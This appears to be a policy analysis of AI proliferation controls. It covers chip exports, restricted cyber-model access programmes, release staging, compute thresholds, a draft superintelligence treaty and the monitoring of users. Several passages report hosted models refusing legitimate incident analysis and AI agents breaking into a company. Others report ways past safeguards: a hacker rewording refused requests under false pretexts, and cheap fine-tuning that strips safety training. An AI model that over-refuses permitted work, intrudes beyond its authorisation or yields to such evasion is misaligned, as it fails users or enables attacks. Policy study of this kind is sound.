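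The record before November gives less reason for optimism. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, after almost four years of chip controls. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, reports that independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among all model families on several general benchmarks. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated attacks. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies, but says that developers have adapted by making their models more efficient. Critics in Lawfare call it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

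Kimi's success is a poor test of strict controls, however, because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad until November. Controls with that loophole did not stop Moonshot from getting close to the frontier, but nobody knows how much better its models would have been with unlimited chips.

The delay to GLM-5.5 is also weak evidence that chip controls work. The model was running late before the November rule could have had much effect, and one source blamed the delay partly on safeguards that American companies had added to their hosted models to prevent distillation. Whether Chinese open-weight models fall further behind during 2027 will be a better test, though analysts would still have to separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the safeguards.

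Chip shortages could also make published models easier for small actors to use. A company with little compute has more reason to design a model that needs less of it. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. At one byte per parameter, its weights fit on a single server with eight H200s, while a three-trillion-parameter model would need three of these servers. A shortage may also encourage companies to publish weights, since others can then run the model for customers the developer doesn't have the chips to serve. These effects could offset part of the delay, though there isn't enough evidence to say how much.

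The case for chip controls is stronger when the concern is a race between large developers. Amodei's condition for slowing down was that American companies give up no more than their lead over China, so a longer lead would allow a longer pause. According to Just Security, controls may indeed gain time but are unlikely to determine who leads in AI. But companies could use that time to keep racing, and tighter controls may make China less willing to join an agreement. Controls also leave fewer actors with the most capable models, one of the dangers Sastry and colleagues warn about.

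## What can restrictions on access and release achieve?

Developers can restrict access to their own models without any export law. This holds back low-resource actors more than it holds back states or well-funded criminal groups, which have other ways to get similar capabilities. But the effect lasts only until another developer publishes a comparable model. For computer attacks, that has recently taken four to seven months.

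### From selected partners to open weights

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes access as a spectrum, from systems that only their developer uses to weights that anyone can download. The important boundary is where the weights become public and the developer loses the control that came with hosting them.

| Who has access | What the developer can observe | What it can withdraw |
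|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | who they are, what they do and usually their requests | any partner's access |
| Verified users | their identity and usually their requests | a user's access, or help with certain tasks |
| Anyone with an account | requests, but often little about who sends them | accounts, or the whole model |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | almost nothing | nothing that people already have |

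A developer can offer several of these at once, as Anthropic did when it released one underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and to a small group as Mythos 5. But a developer that hosts a model can't always see how people use it. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests, and others reach the model through another company's platform. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that such customers may get only limited access to its most permissive security models.

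### Glasswing and verified access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), there were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, and that it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely.

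In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

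Anthropic has since moved the Glasswing partners into a larger scheme that other security professionals can join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the scheme's three tiers, which took effect on 6 October.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
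| Red Team | authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | organisations | 75 | two weeks |
| Specialized | authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | organisations | 25 | none |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team access must also confirm that they run background checks and control their employees' devices. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. Anthropic keeps records of what most participants do and can withdraw their access if it sees them breaking its rules.

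All three tiers include the newest Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid account could apply to use a more recent version than Mythos Preview, which only about 50 organisations could use six months earlier. The researcher would still get less help with attacks than a Glasswing partner, because the tier determines which safeguards remain.

OpenAI gave more people access from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could increasingly automate. But it still chooses the criteria, and it began by offering its most permissive model only to vetted security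 companies, organisations and researchers.

By August, OpenAI had two tiers of access, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security, which can also help with authorised attacks. Both require identity checks, continuous monitoring and a binding agreement, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, and since September users have needed a hardware security key.

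Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often each version answered requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, the Daybreak Blue version answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, answered 95%. Verification for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, therefore made almost no difference to these requests. It may help more with the routine defensive work that tier is meant for, which this test did not measure.

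Identity checks help against users who get past a model's safeguards by lying about their purpose. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a lone hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to attack at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten policy violations. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security tests, and when a model objected, he reworded the request. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing what the user intends. Identity checks don't reveal intentions, but they make users easier to find afterwards and let a developer check whether a company does security testing. They don't prevent misuse through stolen accounts or by dishonest employees.

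The schemes also give two companies a lot of power over who can defend themselves. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A hospital without access faces the same attackers as one that has it. Anthropic and OpenAI also make money from hosted access, so they have a financial interest in how much restriction is considered necessary.

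### The voluntary US framework

The US government also wants to see powerful models before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that calls for classified tests to identify "covered frontier models", those with advanced capabilities in computer attack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

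The order gave officials until 1 August to design a framework that developers could join voluntarily. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents this as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, and stresses that the order creates no mandatory licence for developing or publishing models. Just Security argues that the order could not have created such a licence without a law to support it.

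Companies may have less choice in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 26 June, two weeks after the export directive against Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the government finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that developers may learn little about how the government tested their models and have few ways to challenge the result.

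Early access could help agencies repair their systems before attackers have the same tools. It could also make it easier for American companies to delay their releases, because each would know that the government was asking its rivals to do the same. But a foreign developer that plans to publish its model weights has no reason to join, and its models are the ones that most low-resource actors can get.

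### Who has to wait?

The benefit of delaying access to a model depends on who is delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and the many defenders outside a developer's chosen partners. If a developer withholds a model, a sophisticated adversary might steal it, distil it, build its own or use a foreign one. A small company that wants to protect its network usually can't do most of these.

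Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If group *i* finds substitutes at a rate of *λᵢ* a year, its average wait is 1/*λᵢ* years, and the chance that it has found one by time *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*λᵢt*). Releasing the model raises that chance to 100% immediately. If the full capability is worth *qᵢ* to the group, the expected amount that release adds by time *t* is therefore

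*qᵢe*^(−*λᵢt*).

The table shows this amount as a share of the full capability, using the rates in Commey's baseline. They are assumptions, not measurements.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Added at six months | Added at one year | Added at two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 70% | 50% | 25% |
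| Opportunistic attackers | near 0 | very long | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Even if the model were withheld, 61% of sophisticated adversaries would have found a substitute after a year, so release would add the capability only for the other 39%. A larger share of defenders would still lack a substitute, so they would gain more from release. Restricting the model therefore gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders. But release gives opportunistic attackers almost the full capability, because they have no other way to get it. Withholding the model is most effective against this group, which consists mostly of low-resource actors.

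The capability may also be more useful to one side than the other. Commey gives an example in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5, but the capability is worth five times as much to adversaries. After a year, release is worth 5*e*^(−2), or 0.68, to adversaries and *e*^(−0.5), or 0.61, to defenders. Release therefore helps adversaries more, even though they would have found a substitute sooner without it.

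The assumption that opportunistic attackers have no substitute holds only until someone publishes one. If another company published an equivalent model after five months on average, these attackers would acquire a substitute at a rate of 2.4 a year, and release would add only about 9% of the capability at one year. The other two groups would get the published model at the same time, but Commey treats their waiting times as independent. He acknowledges that his model leaves out such shared events. Low-resource actors normally get substitutes this way, so how long one developer's restraint keeps the capability from them depends mostly on what other developers publish.

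Some of these attackers would have to wait past the publication date. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, and few of these attackers have that many. The rest might have to wait until a hosting company offers the model cheaply or someone produces a smaller version.

### Why no policy wins everywhere

These percentages leave out what each group does with the capability, so they can't show whether release is a good idea. Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. The harms include misuse by opportunistic attackers and a one-time penalty for publishing weights, since nobody can take them back. Commey gives defence more weight when many independent people take part, because they know different software and can protect systems that a few large companies would miss.

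Commey scored each policy using the baseline assumptions, then repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. A higher (less negative) score is better, but the scores only rank the policies, and their units have no other meaning.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations it wins | When it tends to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | −1.46 | 18.3% | severe misuse, slow adversaries |
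| Defender-first window, then open weights | −1.07 | 31.3% | fairly high misuse |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% | moderate misuse |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% | very low misuse |

The shares depend on the range Commey allowed for each input, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, hosted access comes out best in 32.3% of the combinations, almost as many as open weights with safeguards, but with narrower ranges it does so in 7.7%. In the main set, it comes out best in 2.5% of the combinations where misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% of those where misuse is in the highest quarter.

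Two of the baseline assumptions favour open release. The first is that safeguards on open weights would deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though a skilled user can remove them. That could be too optimistic, since a casual attacker can download a copy with the safeguards already removed. The second is how much harm the worst outcomes would do, which is an input to the model. Someone who thinks a small group could kill millions of people would enter a much higher value for the harm from misuse or from irreversible release, and could reach the opposite conclusion from the same equations.

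The model is therefore more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for choosing a policy. It also shows that the disagreement need not be about openness in general. Withholding an AI model from the public does not weaken a state that already has an equivalent capability, but it may still keep that capability from individuals.

### A head start for defenders

A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get an AI model before everyone else, is meant to combine the advantages of restriction and release. In Commey's model, the window gives defenders a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

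Suppose defenders deploy at a rate of *μ* a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years. The probability density for defenders finishing at time *t* is *μe*^(−*μt*), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute then is *e*^(−*λt*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole window gives the chance of success:

*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

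Suppose defenders deploy at a rate of 2 a year, which means they take six months on average, and the window also lasts six months. With *λ* at 0.95, *P* is 2/2.95 × (1 − *e*^(−1.475)), or about 52%. Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 would give about 60%.

Making defenders faster helps more than giving them more time. In the illustration, doubling the window to a year raises their chance of success to 64%, while doubling the deployment rate raises it to 74%. Even an unlimited window would give only 68%, because adversaries keep looking for substitutes. If adversaries took five months on average to find one, instead of about a year, the defenders' chance of success in the six-month window would fall to 40%. Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to results, such as tested repairs and the number of systems protected, as well as to a date.

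The best real example so far is Glasswing. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Moonshot published the weights of a model comparable to Mythos 5 in simulated attacks in November, about seven months after the Glasswing partners began work. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the update. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing the flaws has become the bottleneck. According to a joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Glasswing made defenders much faster at finding flaws, but the deployment rate in the formula depends on the slowest step.

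The benefit also depends on how many defenders get access. If 200,000 organisations needed it, giving it to about 200 would cover only 0.1% of them. The benefit would extend beyond those 200, because a repair to Linux protects everyone who installs it. But that repair doesn't help a hospital whose weakness is its own old or badly configured software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a further $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, which may speed up repairs to widely shared code.

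### Testing a model before publishing its weights

Nobody can take back published weights, so a developer has to judge before release what other people could do with them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes an early attempt from August 2025. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and computer attacks. It then compared the fine-tuned models with other open models and with its own closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's threshold for high risk in both fields.

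The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model. However, the modified model could still have been very close to o3. Zhang reports that on one biology test the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that leading Chinese open models did about as well.

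OpenAI's method has an important advantage over testing the model as released, because an attacker may remove the safeguards. The test also simulated a capable attacker, since OpenAI's own staff did the fine-tuning. If they could not make the model very dangerous, a low-resource actor probably couldn't at the time. But better techniques may appear later, and they would work on weights that people downloaded in 2025. Comparing each model with those already available also allows a long series of small increases in risk.

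Later releases followed different patterns. Z.AI let security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. British and American government testers examined K3 shortly before the weights were due. The British institute's comparison of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Mythos 5 appeared in December, after the weights were public.

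By comparison, OpenAI took 264 days in 2019 to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it. Eleven days may be enough to find an obvious danger, but not for most organisations to prepare for it.

Tests also cannot prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but not rule it out. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang proposes that developers specify before a test which attackers they are worried about, including those attackers' skills, money, organisation and available time. Readers would then at least know which attackers a good result covers.

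### The case against restriction

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models can move the danger somewhere less visible instead of reducing it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, devotes much of the argument to countries that cannot train a frontier model. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those have the chips AI needs. The rest must either run a published model on whatever machines they have or send their data to a foreign company. If nobody publishes good models, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators.

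As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that an attacker denied a particular dangerous model would find an equally good one. An employee barred from using one chatbot at work can choose from many others, but a person who wants help with a weapon may have few alternatives.

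The point about dependence is stronger, because the export directive in June cut off every foreign user of two frontier models without warning, and a country that relied on them could have done nothing about it. Publishing less dangerous models would meet many of these countries' needs, since translating documents or supporting doctors doesn't require a model that can break into computer networks. But general models usually improve at useful and dangerous tasks together, so a government that accepts only the safer models may also have to accept weaker ones.

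Gomes also objects that restrictions on publishing don't address how people remove safeguards. Hosted models can be vulnerable too. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of the hosted model GPT-3.5 Turbo, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. But a company that hosts a model can screen the examples customers submit, test the modified model or end the service, none of which is possible with published weights.

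Gomes would put safeguards in chips instead of restricting publication. The chips could record large training runs, check that the most capable models run only on approved machines, and periodically report that they still comply. He admits that older chips would remain in use for years and that the plan needs the cooperation of a few manufacturers. Rules for large training runs and frontier models would also not cover the many low-resource actors who use small models on ordinary computers. The plan could help large developers keep promises to each other, but it would do much less to stop low-resource actors, against whom withholding weights works best.

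Uren, who described the lone hacker, calls trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run such a model at home. The spread of Mythos-level skills since June supports his forecast. Delay could still help, because the preparation he recommends takes time.

Perhaps the best evidence for open models is Hugging Face's response after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company in July 2026. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to Commey, hosted frontier models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

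Safeguards that treat an attacker and a victim alike can therefore do harm during an emergency. Verified access might have avoided the refusals if the company had arranged it beforehand. Commey also suggests giving approved defenders an unpublished model to run on their own machines. But a leak becomes more likely as more organisations hold copies. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted alternative ready.

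### Publishing in stages

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing, in which a model's openness depends on demonstrated safety. A developer would share a more dangerous model with fewer people, and publish its weights only with credible evidence that society can manage the risks. The proposal also includes investment in public preparation and better safeguards inside models. It would leave most small open models alone, because open models vary so much in size that treating them all alike would make little sense. Of the ten most downloaded models the paper examined, the largest was about 400 times the size of the smallest.

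One objection is that developers can't supply the evidence. If tests cannot prove that a model is safe, a strict version of the rule would prevent every release, while a loose one would let developers approve their own models. A workable standard would have to address a narrower question, such as whether a determined team could get significantly more help with a pandemic weapon from the model than from existing tools. OpenAI came fairly close to answering that question for one model in its 2025 gpt-oss study. Another possible condition is that defenders have already repaired most of the flaws the model can find, which they can at least count.

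Another objection is that companies can ignore the standard. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. When they wrote, companies had no common standard for these decisions. Meta had published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't promise one. Licence terms are no substitute for a standard, since Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes that its licence prohibited.

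A staged approach could still work if the few companies able to publish a near-frontier model adopted similar conditions. They would need to agree on which capabilities call for a delay and what defenders must finish before it ends, but not on how open AI should be in general. Z.AI roughly followed a staged approach when it released GLM-5.3, but it alone decided when the model was ready for the public.

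## What can monitoring achieve, and how intrusive would it have to be?

A handful of inspectors can check what a large data centre is doing without learning anything about most people's lives. Checking what people do with models they have downloaded, however, would require watching their computers. Monitoring customers who rent computing power, users of hosted models or buyers of synthetic DNA would be less intrusive than that, but more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

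### Large training runs

A *compute threshold* is a number of training operations above which a developer has to report a model, test it or ask permission. Regulators can apply one before a model exists, because they can work out the size of a training run from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration. By contrast, nobody can reliably predict what an untrained model will be able to do. A threshold also spares small teams the paperwork.

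President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses the same threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, going by Kaplan's December statement. His figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since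 June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most rivals because it believes it trains models more efficiently. Outsiders can't check this because rivals keep their figures secret.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would not help for long. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. The lower threshold would also miss some strong open-weight models that already exist, such as Kimi K2.5.

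In the Cambridge master's dissertation *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that compute thresholds suit an industry of huge, visible projects and will work less well as capable models get smaller. Kembery also cites an estimate that giving a trained model better prompts and supporting software can improve it as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but Kembery finds it unclear what evidence or procedure they would use, and each cut would cover more small teams that pose little danger.

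In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN feared that unmonitored computers might soon be powerful enough to defeat agreements based on tracking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that training Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that the latest methods would reduce this to 10^26. At the speed assumed earlier, that would still occupy 10,000 chips for months, which a small group could not do unnoticed. If Nesov is roughly right, compute thresholds can still catch an attempt to reach the frontier, but they are becoming less effective at catching models that match the frontier of a year or two ago.

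Counting operations also doesn't show how a developer uses its models internally. Outside evaluators like those Anthropic has agreed to host can check this, which is practical when there are only a few developers to watch.

### A draft treaty to limit training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence built before anyone knows how to control it could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

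The treaty would require every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach the treaty's limits and the thresholds above, assuming they work with 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed.

| Training operations | What happens above this number | Time on 16 H100s |
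|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | draft treaty: training needs approval and monitoring | 7 days |
| 10^23 | draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models | 73 days |
| 10^24 | draft treaty: ban on training new models | 2 years |
| 10^25 | EU presumes systemic risk; Anthropic's proposed threshold | 20 years |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 applies | 200 years |

Countries would have 120 days to find their large clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of the chips.

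A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would hand over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. To check that chips were doing only what their owners declared, inspectors could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

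Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Enforcing a limit of 16 H100s would therefore depend heavily on sales records, police work and informants. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities and has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

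Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that hardware report how much computation it does to its custodian and an international agency. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough to resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, and they know of little progress since.

Lowering the limits can't continue indefinitely. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate of a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in about four years, which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in a week. At the newer sixfold estimate, the same drop would take two and a half years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong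 to try.

The treaty would therefore restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites and on better AI chips, but would allow research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the *transformer*, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, or about two years of progress at once. A similar breakthrough could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

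Enforcing this would mean watching people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical to progress. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft, lists 28 possible mechanisms. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice, and tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The plan also gives governments power over which ideas computer scientists may work on and publish, which is a serious drawback even if the restrictions stay as narrow as the drafters hope.

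The treaty would do little about models that people have already downloaded. It leaves sets of sixteen H100s unmonitored, and these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a trillion-parameter open-weight model. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using published models. They set the limit of 10^23 FLOP to prevent large modifications to them, but fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards can take far less computation.

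They also acknowledge that once just running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how developers train them, which would be more invasive. Some open-weight models can carry out a complete simulated network attack, which suggests this problem is getting closer, at least for cyberattacks.

### Customers who rent computing power

Governments could require companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers' identities, as banks must, and to keep records and report unusually large jobs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for the foreign customers of American providers. The chip rule of November 2026 also gives data centres abroad a reason to identify their customers, because whether a shipment needs a licence can depend on who those customers are.

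A provider can estimate the size of a job from the number of chips and how long the customer uses them, without reading the customer's data. But if a customer split a run of 10^25 operations evenly among ten providers, each would see only 10^24, and they would have to compare records to detect that the run had reached a threshold of 10^25. Splitting a run this way is slow and technically difficult today, which is one reason the draft treaty would restrict research into making it easier.

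The bigger problem is that running a model takes little compute. A customer who rents eight chips for a week, each running at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, performs about 2 × 10^21 operations. That is 0.02% of a 10^25-operation threshold, and any small business might rent as much, so reporting large jobs would never reveal this customer. Checking every customer's identity would at least help investigators after an attack, unless the customer had used a false identity or a provider in a country that doesn't require the check.

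Customers who value privacy could also go to decentralised marketplaces, where many owners rent out spare machines. Kembery doubts that these marketplaces would check identities even if they could. They were tiny in 2024. One, Akash, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. By Nvidia's figures, 85 A100s are about as fast as 27 H100s, which is far too few to train a frontier model but enough to run many downloaded ones.

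### Users of hosted models

A developer that hosts a model can see much more than a cloud company can. Besides the requests, it can usually read the model's answers and any commands the model runs, and link them to an account and a payment method. It can also compare conversations over time. A question about a laboratory technique may be innocent by itself but alarming after several others from the same account.

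Monitoring makes it possible to intervene before an attack but doesn't guarantee that anyone will, as the case of Uren's lone hacker showed. According to Scher and colleagues, many AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but it is unclear whether they catch everyone or whether monitoring will stay reliable as models improve. It is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous.

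Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy. People ask AI models about their health, their marriages and their legal problems, and stored conversations can leak or end up with the police. Automated screening that keeps only suspicious exchanges would be less intrusive, but a reviewer would have less context for judging them.

The developer loses all of this information when someone runs published weights on their own machine. A hosting site may count downloads, but it can't track the copies. Kembery gives the example of GPT4chan, a model trained on racist hate speech, which people downloaded nearly 1,500 times before Hugging Face took it down. Stricter monitoring of hosted models may also drive the most careful attackers to open-weight ones. The attackers still using hosted models would tend to be careless or unable to run a model themselves, and catching them would still be worthwhile.

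### Orders for synthetic DNA

A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they can ask who the customer is and why they want the sequence. This screening works equally well whether the person used a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It doesn't help against cyberattacks, which don't need such materials.

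In the United States, screening policy has worked mainly through research funding. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded buyers were to use companies that screen their orders, and an executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version. Neither required every company to screen every customer. Britain also published voluntary guidance for companies in 2024.

Screening has several gaps. An attacker may find a company that doesn't screen, or split an order among companies so that none sees enough to recognise it. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, with no outside company involved. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

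To close the gap left by benchtop machines, Bostrom suggested having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine. He also recommended stricter identity checks throughout the biotechnology supply industry and better tracking of key equipment. These measures would inconvenience biologists but affect almost no one else.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

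Bostrom considers much more intrusive monitoring for cases where such measures fail. He asks what could save civilisation from something like easy nukes once the knowledge and materials were everywhere. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and could not be deterred. States would then have to intercept people while they were still preparing, which he calls *preventive policing*.

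Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. If AI detects something suspicious, an officer watches the video and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector, the police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

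The tag would let the authorities monitor how people use downloaded models. Encryption would not prevent this, because the authorities could see whatever a person typed and whatever appeared on the screen. It is hard to think of a less intrusive system that would reliably reveal what millions of people do on their own computers.

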